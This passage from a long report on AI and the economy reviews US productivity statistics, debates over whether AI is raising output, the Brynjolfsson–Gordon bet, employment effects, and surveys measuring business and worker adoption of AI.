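| Potlogea and Ho, GATE default | More than 17 | When AI can do 30% of tasks | D |
| Davidson and colleagues | No upper limit in the formula | Within six years, given full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere | D |

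## Productivity and employment statistics

US data for checking growth forecasts come mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures productivity, employment and pay. In its latest figures, labour productivity was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Productivity growth since the pandemic has been faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the computer boom around 2000. Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed. Even if it has, growth of this size would fit both the normal-technology forecast and a transformative-AI forecast in which the break from past trends has yet to come.

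### How BLS measures productivity

To measure output for labour productivity, BLS starts from inflation-adjusted GDP and subtracts general government, non-profit institutions and private households. The headline nonfarm business series also excludes farms. To measure hours, BLS starts from a monthly survey of employers, subtracts paid leave, and adds off-the-clock work and the hours of the self-employed. BLS counts no hours for AI systems, so if a firm uses AI to produce as much as before with half the staff hours, its output per hour doubles.

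TFP also requires an estimate of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) values the services of 90 types of asset, from buildings to software, and weights workers' hours by the pay associated with their age, education and sex. It combines capital and labour according to their shares of total cost, then divides output by these combined inputs. In 2025, according to the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%. TFP grew by the remainder, which BLS gives as 0.8%.

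The same release attributes about 0.9 points of the 2.2% growth in labour productivity in 2025 to more capital per hour, 0.4 points to a more skilled workforce and 0.8 points to TFP, with a small rounding difference. The split matters for AI because new data centres add to capital, so a boom in AI investment can raise output per hour while TFP barely moves.

BLS publishes labour productivity every quarter and often revises it substantially. In March 2026 it first estimated annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Less than three weeks later, FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported that the estimate had fallen to 1.8%, because output growth had been revised from 2.6% to 1.5%. The estimate for the previous quarter was revised up, from 4.9% to 5.2%. Annual figures are steadier, but they also change. The official estimate for 2024 was 2.7% when Marketplace's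 *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported it, and it is now 3.0%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes total factor productivity (TFP) for the whole economy once a year, in March, and the breakdown by industry late in the year. The first estimate for the latest year uses only six broad classes of capital, because data on all 90 arrive later. BLS also revised its 2024 industry figures three months after publishing them, partly to include an annual correction to the employer survey (BLS, *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026).

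### The latest readings

US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning it would rise 3.6% over a year at that quarter's pace. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that output rose 3.7% and hours rose 0.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. The increase over four quarters, 2.1%, is a better guide to the trend than either quarter alone.

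The table's figures for 1995–2004 and the 2010s come from Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist whose analysis appears below. The others come from BLS.

| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2025 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0 | Not given |
| 2010s | About 1.5 | Not given |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
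| 2025 | 2.2, later revised to 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | Not yet published |

Productivity growth was weak in the 2010s, so current growth looks better compared with that decade than with the whole period since 1987.

The industry figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released on 20 November 2026 show little sign of a broad productivity boom in 2025. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose in 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. For 2024, BLS had counted increases in 13 of 21 industries, according to its *Productivity News Releases*. The two counts are only roughly comparable because they cover different numbers of industries. Neither covers 2026, so they don't measure the effects of that year's much stronger AI systems.

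### Brynjolfsson's claim and the objections

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, director of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that the AI productivity take-off had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes the evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. Growth that strong with so few new workers implied that each worker was producing more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He concluded that the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but said that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

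The official figures for 2025 were lower. BLS now puts productivity growth at 2.1% on the annual average, and at 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Annual average growth was slower than in 2024, and TFP growth fell by almost half. The trend since the pandemic is still higher, but 2025 does not stand out as the year it began.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures at the time of Brynjolfsson's article. Others accept that productivity has picked up but dispute the cause. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post supporting Brynjolfsson, his co-author Daniel Rock suggests that the AI now affecting the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and he thinks generative AI is still too new to show up. If he is right, the current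 figures are of little use for testing either forecast, because both forecasts are about newer systems.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, makes a more detailed objection in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output per hour can rise because output grows faster or because hours grow more slowly. Luck finds that since 2022 output has grown at about its 2013–19 pace, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. Luck thinks the present looks more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms used fewer hours of labour.

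Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, did not predict which industries had slower growth in hours or which became more productive. Luck also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts TFP for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

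This is good evidence that AI did not drive the early part of the pickup. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the industry productivity data stop in 2024. Surplus workers can also raise productivity growth only until firms have used up the surplus, and the pickup has lasted more than four years. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose mainly because output grew. If output keeps growing at nearly 4% a year while hours stay flat, Luck's comparison with 2009 will become harder to defend.

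Even then, hours may be flat because the labour force is growing slowly, rather than because of firms' behaviour. Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics pointed to this slow growth in Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026). A shortage of new workers would hold hours down whether or not AI was replacing existing ones.

### Syverson's analysis

In August 2026 the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, published Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Syverson treats the large rise and fall in productivity during the pandemic as mostly a measurement problem, caused by changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. After this ended in mid-2022, productivity grew by about 2.2% a year, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. If the difference lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise.

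The timing suggests that AI was not the only initial cause. When the acceleration began, AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Workers were changing jobs and people were starting businesses at unusually high rates during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. But AI could be sustaining the acceleration now even if something else started it. By 2025, AI investment was large enough to stand out in the national statistics, and more firms were using the technology. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the acceleration lasts.

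He then asks whether the sectors that use AI most have improved most. He calculates each sector's contribution to national growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. He compares the change in each sector's average contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI, weighted by employment, in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

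Sectors with higher AI adoption tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. This was mainly because of retail, where productivity accelerated strongly even though few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice". The warning is important because retail is evidence that something other than AI can greatly accelerate productivity in a large sector. Retail led TFP gains in 2024 and wholesale trade led them in 2025, and neither is among the heaviest users of AI on Syverson's list.

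Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, had already found a similar pattern in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, which compared industries from late 2023 to mid-2025. On average, an industry with an AI adoption rate 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year faster. Differences in adoption explained 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much their contributions to national growth had changed. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported less use of AI.

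Information and professional services were already among the leading contributors to productivity growth before the pandemic, so the 2 points can't be treated as the effect of AI. These industries may both grow quickly and try new software early. Çakır Melek and Miller also found the gains more concentrated than in the 2010s. When they ranked industries from the lowest contribution to the highest, the running total stayed below zero until they had counted about 64% of the economy. Such concentration is common early in the spread of a technology, but a few industries doing well by chance would also produce it. Broader gains over the next few years would favour the explanation that a technology is spreading.

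### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase" comes from the J-curve, an idea he developed with Rock and Syverson. The J-curve rests on statisticians leaving out investment in reorganisation, such as training staff and redesigning processes. When employees redesign a firm for AI, statisticians usually count their hours but not the new organisation they create, although they would count an office built by the same employees as output.

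A hypothetical firm uses 100 hours of labour to produce 100 units. To prepare for AI, it moves 5 of those hours to reorganisation work worth 5 units. In the next period, everyone returns to ordinary production, and the better organisation raises output to 110 units.

| Period | Hours | Measured output | Uncounted investment | Measured output per hour | True output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
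| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reorganisation | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Harvest | 100 | 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% and then jumps by about 16%, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 10%. A second error affects TFP in the harvest period. The new organisation is a form of capital that helps produce the 110 units, but it is not counted among the inputs, so statisticians attribute all its returns to TFP.

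Syverson and his co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of 10% or more. Slow measured productivity growth alongside widespread use of AI would therefore not prove that AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity in less than the roughly 30 years that electricity took, because AI needs no specialised hardware or skills.

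The idea that productivity gains arrive only after a period of investment can make a forecast untestable, because supporters can attribute slow growth to the investment phase and fast growth to the gains that follow. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance when the gains should begin and how much firms are spending on reorganisation in the meantime.

The J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of growth. For true growth of 3.2% a year to look like 2.2% for ten years, uncounted investment would have to rise to about 9% of true output, which is a lot but not absurd given the errors found for earlier technologies. For true growth of 20% to look like 2%, uncounted investment would have to reach 15% of true output after one year and 39% after three. People would notice if more than a third of the economy's output were going into reorganisation. The J-curve can therefore reconcile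 slow measured growth with the smaller AI booms in economists' models, but not with explosive growth that is already under way.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon wager

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, the Northwestern University economist who wrote *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, though he told Marketplace that the bet was more about reputation.

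Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, which is lower than Syverson's figure, so Brynjolfsson needed growth to rise by more than 60%. Gordon expects AI to raise productivity, but not as electricity or computers did. He thinks smartphones and apps were minor improvements compared with replacing horses with trucks, and that AI can automate too few tasks to affect the whole economy much. Brynjolfsson answers that AI affects almost every industry and also speeds up discovery.

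Brynjolfsson is well ahead. BLS puts average growth at 2.2% a year over the 6.75 years from the last quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Ignoring compounding, he needs 18 points of growth over the decade and already has nearly 15, with 3.25 years remaining.

*(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.2) / 3.25 ≈ 0.97*

Growth of just under 1% a year would therefore be enough, and compounding hardly changes the result. If growth dropped immediately to 1.1%, Gordon's figure for the 2010s, the ten-year average would still be about 1.84%. Productivity fell at an annualised rate of 1.6% in the first quarter of 2020, according to Convex Trade, a website that republishes official data, so measuring from the end of that quarter would lower the required growth rate to about 0.7%.

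The 14 people who answered Metaculus' question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning his bet, which looks low. If annual growth typically varies by 0.8 points around a trend of 1.5%, his chance is nearly 90%, and with a trend of 2.2% it is over 99%. He could still lose if there is a deep recession or a large downward revision.

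A win for either Brynjolfsson or Gordon would fit the normal-technology forecast. Earlier general-purpose technologies raised labour productivity growth above 2.5% for a decade or longer, but such gains can come late. Chicago Booth notes that productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year in the two decades to 1994, despite the spread of computers, before accelerating to almost 3%. Brynjolfsson could also win without much contribution from AI. Growth has averaged 2.2% both over the whole period and since mid-2022, so it must have been about 2% before ChatGPT too.

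The final average would be more informative than who wins. Productivity would have to grow by about 4.7% a year from now through 2029 to average 3% for the decade. An average of 2% would hardly help distinguish the two forecasts.

### How long a new trend takes to show

How quickly a new trend becomes visible depends on its distance from the old one and on how much growth varies from year to year. The comparison of growth models above assumed a typical variation of 0.8 points and treated two trends as distinguishable when they differed by twice the uncertainty in the average. Under the same rule:

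*years needed = (2 × yearly variation / difference in trend)²*

Recent years have varied more than this. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists TFP growth of 3.9%, −1.1%, 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% for 2021 to 2025. Their standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points, mostly because of the pandemic. The table uses both values.

| New trend | Old trend | Years needed with variation of 0.8 | Years needed with variation of 1.8 |
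|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5%, as in 2007–19 | About 3 | About 13 |
| 2.5% | 2.2%, as since mid-2022 | About 28 | About 144 |
| 5% | 1.5% | Less than 1 | About 1 |
| 5% | 2.2% | Less than 1 | Less than 2 |

These waiting times are minimums. A real change would have only about a 50% chance of passing the test in that time, and about an 80% chance in twice that time. Recessions and recoveries also last several years, so each new year adds less information than the formula assumes.

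An acceleration in productivity growth from 2.2% to 2.5% would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics for decades. If AI's contribution is that small, it will be detectable in industry comparisons and experiments long before then. Trend growth of 5% or more would show in the first one or two annual figures. BLS published its first annual average for 2025 in early March 2026. On the same timetable, an acceleration to 5% that began in January 2028 would appear in March 2029, and a second strong year would confirm it in March 2030.

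One year of strong productivity growth would not be enough to separate the forecasts, because a recession can raise measured productivity when firms lay off their less productive workers. BLS estimates that changes in the workforce's make-up raised labour input per hour by 2.8% in 2020, compared with about 0.5% in a typical year. A better test is two consecutive years of productivity growth above 5%, with output also growing faster. Suppose the chance of this by 2030 is 20% under the transformative-AI forecast and 0.5% under the normal-technology forecast. The likelihood ratio in favour of the transformative-AI forecast would be 40 if it happened and about 0.8 if it did not. In the second case, a reader who began at even odds would still give the transformative-AI forecast a probability of about 45%.

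### Employment as a companion test

Fast productivity growth could come with more jobs or fewer. If productivity doubled and output stayed the same, half as much labor would be needed, but Syverson explains that in practice lower costs reduce prices and people buy more. New products also create jobs, and people who lose work in one sector can move to others, as they did when farming and then manufacturing shrank. Some workers become more valuable because they work well with AI, while AI can replace others.

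The speed of change best distinguishes the forecasts. According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and the economy easily absorbed the effects on total employment. He thinks an extra 5 to 10 points a year might be more than it could absorb. For example, if productivity grew by 7% a year and demand for output by 4%, total hours worked would fall by nearly 3% a year. Large and lasting unemployment without an ordinary recession would therefore be strong evidence against a slow, normal transition. Low unemployment is only weak evidence for such a transition, since both camps expect people to keep most jobs until strong AGI arrives.

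Unemployment was below 5% in May 2026, when Thompson cited it in support of the slow account. Both hiring and layoffs have been low. In September 2026, according to Times of Oman, employers hired 5.4 million people, laid off or discharged 1.6 million, and had 7.5 million open jobs. Mass displacement by AI should produce more layoffs or more people who cannot find work. Slow growth in the labour force would reduce hiring without causing either, so slow job growth alone is a poor measure of AI's effect on employment.

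Young workers may lose out first, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. In a 2025 study, Brynjolfsson found that AI was disproportionately affecting entry-level workers, especially those aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. Ma also cites Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown accepts that earlier job cuts in the sector probably corrected overhiring during the pandemic. But because the cuts continued while the industry boomed, he concludes that AI is now making a large contribution to productivity.

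Other research finds little effect on jobs. Syverson reviews workplace studies, surveys of firms and executives, and research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard on generative AI's early effects on the labour market. He concludes that AI had "remarkably little" effect on employment, positive or negative, in its first couple of years of use. Similarly, none of the six measures of AI exposure in Luck's industry comparison predicted where firms would cut back on labour.

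These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different groups of workers. If, for illustration, young people in highly exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs and AI reduces their employment by 15%, total employment falls by 0.3%. A drop that small could easily go unnoticed in figures for a whole industry, and it would fit both forecasts. The losses would favour the transformative-AI forecast only if they spread to experienced workers and to many occupations within a few years, while output kept growing.

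Labour's share of output, the part that goes to workers in pay and benefits, is another check. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation, while productivity rose 2.1%. If business output prices rose as fast as consumer prices, that gap would reduce labour's share by just over half a percentage point in a year.

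Machines replacing people could cause a decline of this kind, but so could weak bargaining power. Nicole Cervi, an economist at the bank Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that workers are changing jobs less often, which may be holding back wages. If labour's share fell by half a percentage point a year, it would take more than 20 years to reach 40%, which is easily consistent with the normal-technology forecast. A fall of several points within two or three years would be much harder to reconcile with that forecast, especially if output were accelerating and experienced workers were losing their jobs.

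## Surveys and records of AI use

AI can change how people work long before the change shows up in productivity statistics, so surveys and payment records should give earlier evidence. Adoption rate, intensity of use and delegation are easy to confuse. Delegation is work that AI does without a person checking each step. An accountant who asks a chatbot one question a month counts fully towards the adoption rate but adds almost nothing to intensity. If AI prepares a firm's tax returns and the accountant checks one in fifty, the firm has delegated the work.

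Almost any adoption rate in 2030 would fit both forecasts. Under the normal-technology forecast, people use AI more intensively as they learn what it is good for, and they delegate work to it last, especially where mistakes are serious. This forecast still allows for delegation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, according to a critical summary, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Under the transformative-AI forecast, delegation could also be slow in ordinary firms for some years, because AI companies hand over their own research to AI first. AI then takes over whole jobs quickly. Delegation is therefore the best measure for telling the forecasts apart, but no statistical agency publishes a regular figure for it.

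### What US businesses report

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said in September 2023 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the rate rose to about 18%.

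In *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau reported AI use rates between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows a rate of 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. If the rate keeps rising by about 8 points a year, it will reach roughly 60% at the end of 2030.

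Firms have also begun to adopt AI faster than they planned. In spring 2026 their answers implied an adoption rate of about 22% by the autumn, and the October figure was higher. In late 2023 they had been too optimistic. They expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's description of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

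Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the Census Bureau's six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Willison also noted that, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, adding that people formerly called it AI. A jump or dip in the next few readings could come from the new name.

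The most detailed Census evidence comes from extra questions the bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those it approached. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees used generative AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using AI as a business, so some use begins with staff rather than management.

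The supplement also gives a rough upper limit on delegation. In a poster on the same data, Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. So at most 34% had used it to replace any tasks, and 71% of those that did had replaced only a small number.

*0.18 × 0.34 × 0.29 ≈ 0.018*

Fewer than 2% of US firms had handed more than a few tasks to AI at the start of 2026. Even that figure overstates delegation, since a firm can replace a task and still have someone check the result. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it.

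### What executives report and expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Working with central banks helped them recruit real executives without paying them, whereas paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. On average, 69% of firms used some form of AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

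The executives themselves spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI, and 28% did not use it at all. But in the UK, where the researchers had asked the same question in early 2025, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

About nine in ten executives reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29% over the whole period. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, while US employees answering the same question expected employment to rise by 0.5%. UK firms that foresaw job cuts expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

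US executives were the most optimistic about productivity, expecting a gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. That is half the annual gain that Goldman Sachs's economists forecast for the decade after businesses widely adopt AI, and far below the growth that automated research would bring.

The survey's design limits how strong this evidence is. Executives chose among five answers, and the researchers counted the highest, a gain of more than 5%, as 7.5%. Even if every executive had chosen it, the average would have been only about 2.5% a year. The spread of answers is more informative. Only 12% chose the top category, and 60% expected no effect. The same executives have a good record of predicting their sales a year ahead, but they built it in ordinary conditions and may know little about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

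Other executives report more benefit so far. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found productivity gains in a survey of nearly 750 executives, with the largest in high-skill services and finance. Yotzov and colleagues' question may miss small gains, since an executive who guesses AI has added half a percent could reasonably answer "no impact".

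### Why estimates range from 18% to nearly 90%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares three surveys from the end of 2025 that gave US adoption rates between 18% and 78%. Commercial figures widen the range. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and an index from Ramp, which handles business spending.

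| Source | Period | What counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, in Bonney and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks, each firm counting once | 18% |
| Census, in Bonney and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Worker survey, in Allen | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
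| Executive survey, in Allen | November 2025 | US firms that use language models, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Executive survey, in Allen | November 2025 | US firms that use any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

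Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because the surveys count different things. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers and use AI most. Counting every firm once therefore gives a much lower figure than counting workers.

The two Census rows suggest that this explains less than Allen supposes. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between it and the executive survey. Wording probably accounts for much of the rest. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. The executives saw a list that included text generation, visual content, machine learning and robotics, and ticked whatever their firm used. A list reminds people of uses they would not have thought of as AI. When the bureau broadened its question with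 a small change in wording, the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

The surveys also differ in who responds. About a tenth of those answering the Census survey say they don't know whether their firm uses AI, while senior leaders may feel pressure to say that it does. In the McKinsey survey, 36% of respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as the share of all businesses, but the figure covers only Ramp's own sample and misses free tools and AI built into other software.

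Each of these figures is correct, but comparing one with another can't establish a trend. Setting 18% from one survey beside 78% from another a year later would give the false impression that AI use had risen sharply.

### Hours of use

The best US measure of intensity comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The share of workers using generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

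The share of working hours spent using AI is far lower than the share of workers who use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used AI during 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% less than two years earlier. Since 39.2% of workers had used it for work in the previous week, those workers used it for about 16% of their hours, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

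The economists also ask these workers how much longer their work would have taken without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) puts the time saved at 2.2% of all working hours, up from 1.8% a year earlier. If workers had turned all the extra time saved into output, AI would have added a little under 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth over that year. This is well above what the executives reported. Workers may overestimate the savings, or spend some of the saved time on things their employers don't see.

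Use is growing faster in some of the occupations that matter most to the transformative-AI forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in January, citing Gallup polling, that about three in ten technology workers used AI daily but that adoption showed signs of levelling off. But the share of working hours assisted by AI kept rising in computing and mathematical occupations, from 9.7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 15.1% two quarters later, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026). Bick and colleagues also show that the share for scientists rose from 3.9% to 10.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. These occupational figures fluctuate from quarter to quarter, so the direction of change is more reliable than its size.

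The survey measures only the time people spend actively using AI. A programmer who gives an AI agent ten minutes of instructions and leaves it to work for six hours would report ten minutes. This flaw will grow more serious if people delegate more, because hours of use could stay flat or even fall while AI does far more of the work.

Use is also spread thinly across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) combines answers from nearly 14,000 workers with a government database of job tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But AI use among the people who perform a task exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and exceeds 70% for none. For some tasks, including prescribing medical treatment, workers use AI less than researchers had predicted from its abilities. Experience seems to matter a lot, because people who have used AI for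 at least six months use it for more of their tasks. That fits the normal-technology account, in which learning takes time, though six months is a short time.

### User numbers, payments and chat logs

AI companies can count their users exactly, but these counts measure only adoption. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Far fewer people pay. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) reports 35 million paying subscribers for OpenAI as of February 2026, excluding business customers. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in $8.4 billion a year.

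The AI Futures Project suggests that what people will pay for AI may be the simplest measure of how much it matters to them. Revenue shows that customers expect at least that much value, and it is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. Rapid revenue growth is better evidence for widespread use than modest revenue is against it, because competition may keep prices low even if AI does a lot of work. If employers now pay $1 trillion a year for work that AI could do at a tenth of the price, AI companies would earn only $100 billion a year by doing all of it.

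Chat logs should in principle be more informative, since companies can see what people ask for and how long an agent works before anyone replies, but companies rarely know the user's occupation. The working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) warns that classifying chats by task tends to put too many into generic activities common to many occupations. A log also ends when the user closes the window, so the company cannot see whether the user checked the answer, which is what separates assistance from delegation.

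### The dispute over speed

Narayanan and Kapoor think most claims of rapid adoption confuse deployment with diffusion. A developer can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption should be judged by how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI's ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

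They also criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix required a subscription. ChatGPT then took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which they saw as evidence that the early users were curious people trying a free product. OpenAI's later growth to 1.2 billion weekly users has weakened this part of their argument, but not the distinction between access and intensity.

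The use of thinking models provides some evidence for each side. It rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that product design matters more than raw ability. But the rise also shows that a single software update can remove a barrier that looked like slow human learning.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is stronger. As quoted by the AI Futures Project, they describe about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models are hard to test in every situation where they will be used. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulation often requires such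 caution, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences.

The AI Futures Project team answer that this covers only the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to make clinical decisions, a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help with coding, and another in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A doctor can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, so use spreads without a hospital board's approval or the purchasing decisions and training sessions that earlier software required. The team also expect sufficiently capable AI to help remove the remaining barriers.

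Recent data support them on adoption. Health care is one of the most heavily regulated sectors, yet its rate of AI use in the Kent Applied chart rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in eleven months, moving further above the average for all businesses. The figures provide much less evidence about delegation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors' use of AI includes transcribing dictated notes, and that in an American Medical Association survey only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Prospect reports that it also employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. In all of these examples, a doctor still makes the decision.

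The two camps are mostly describing different quantities. They disagree about whether widespread consultation of AI will quickly turn into delegation, and whether AI itself will speed up that change. Surveys of today's AI cannot settle the second question, because the AI Futures Project's claim is about much more capable systems.

### Electricity, the PC and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. About 20% of US adults used a PC within three years of the first mass-market model. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI three years after ChatGPT's release.

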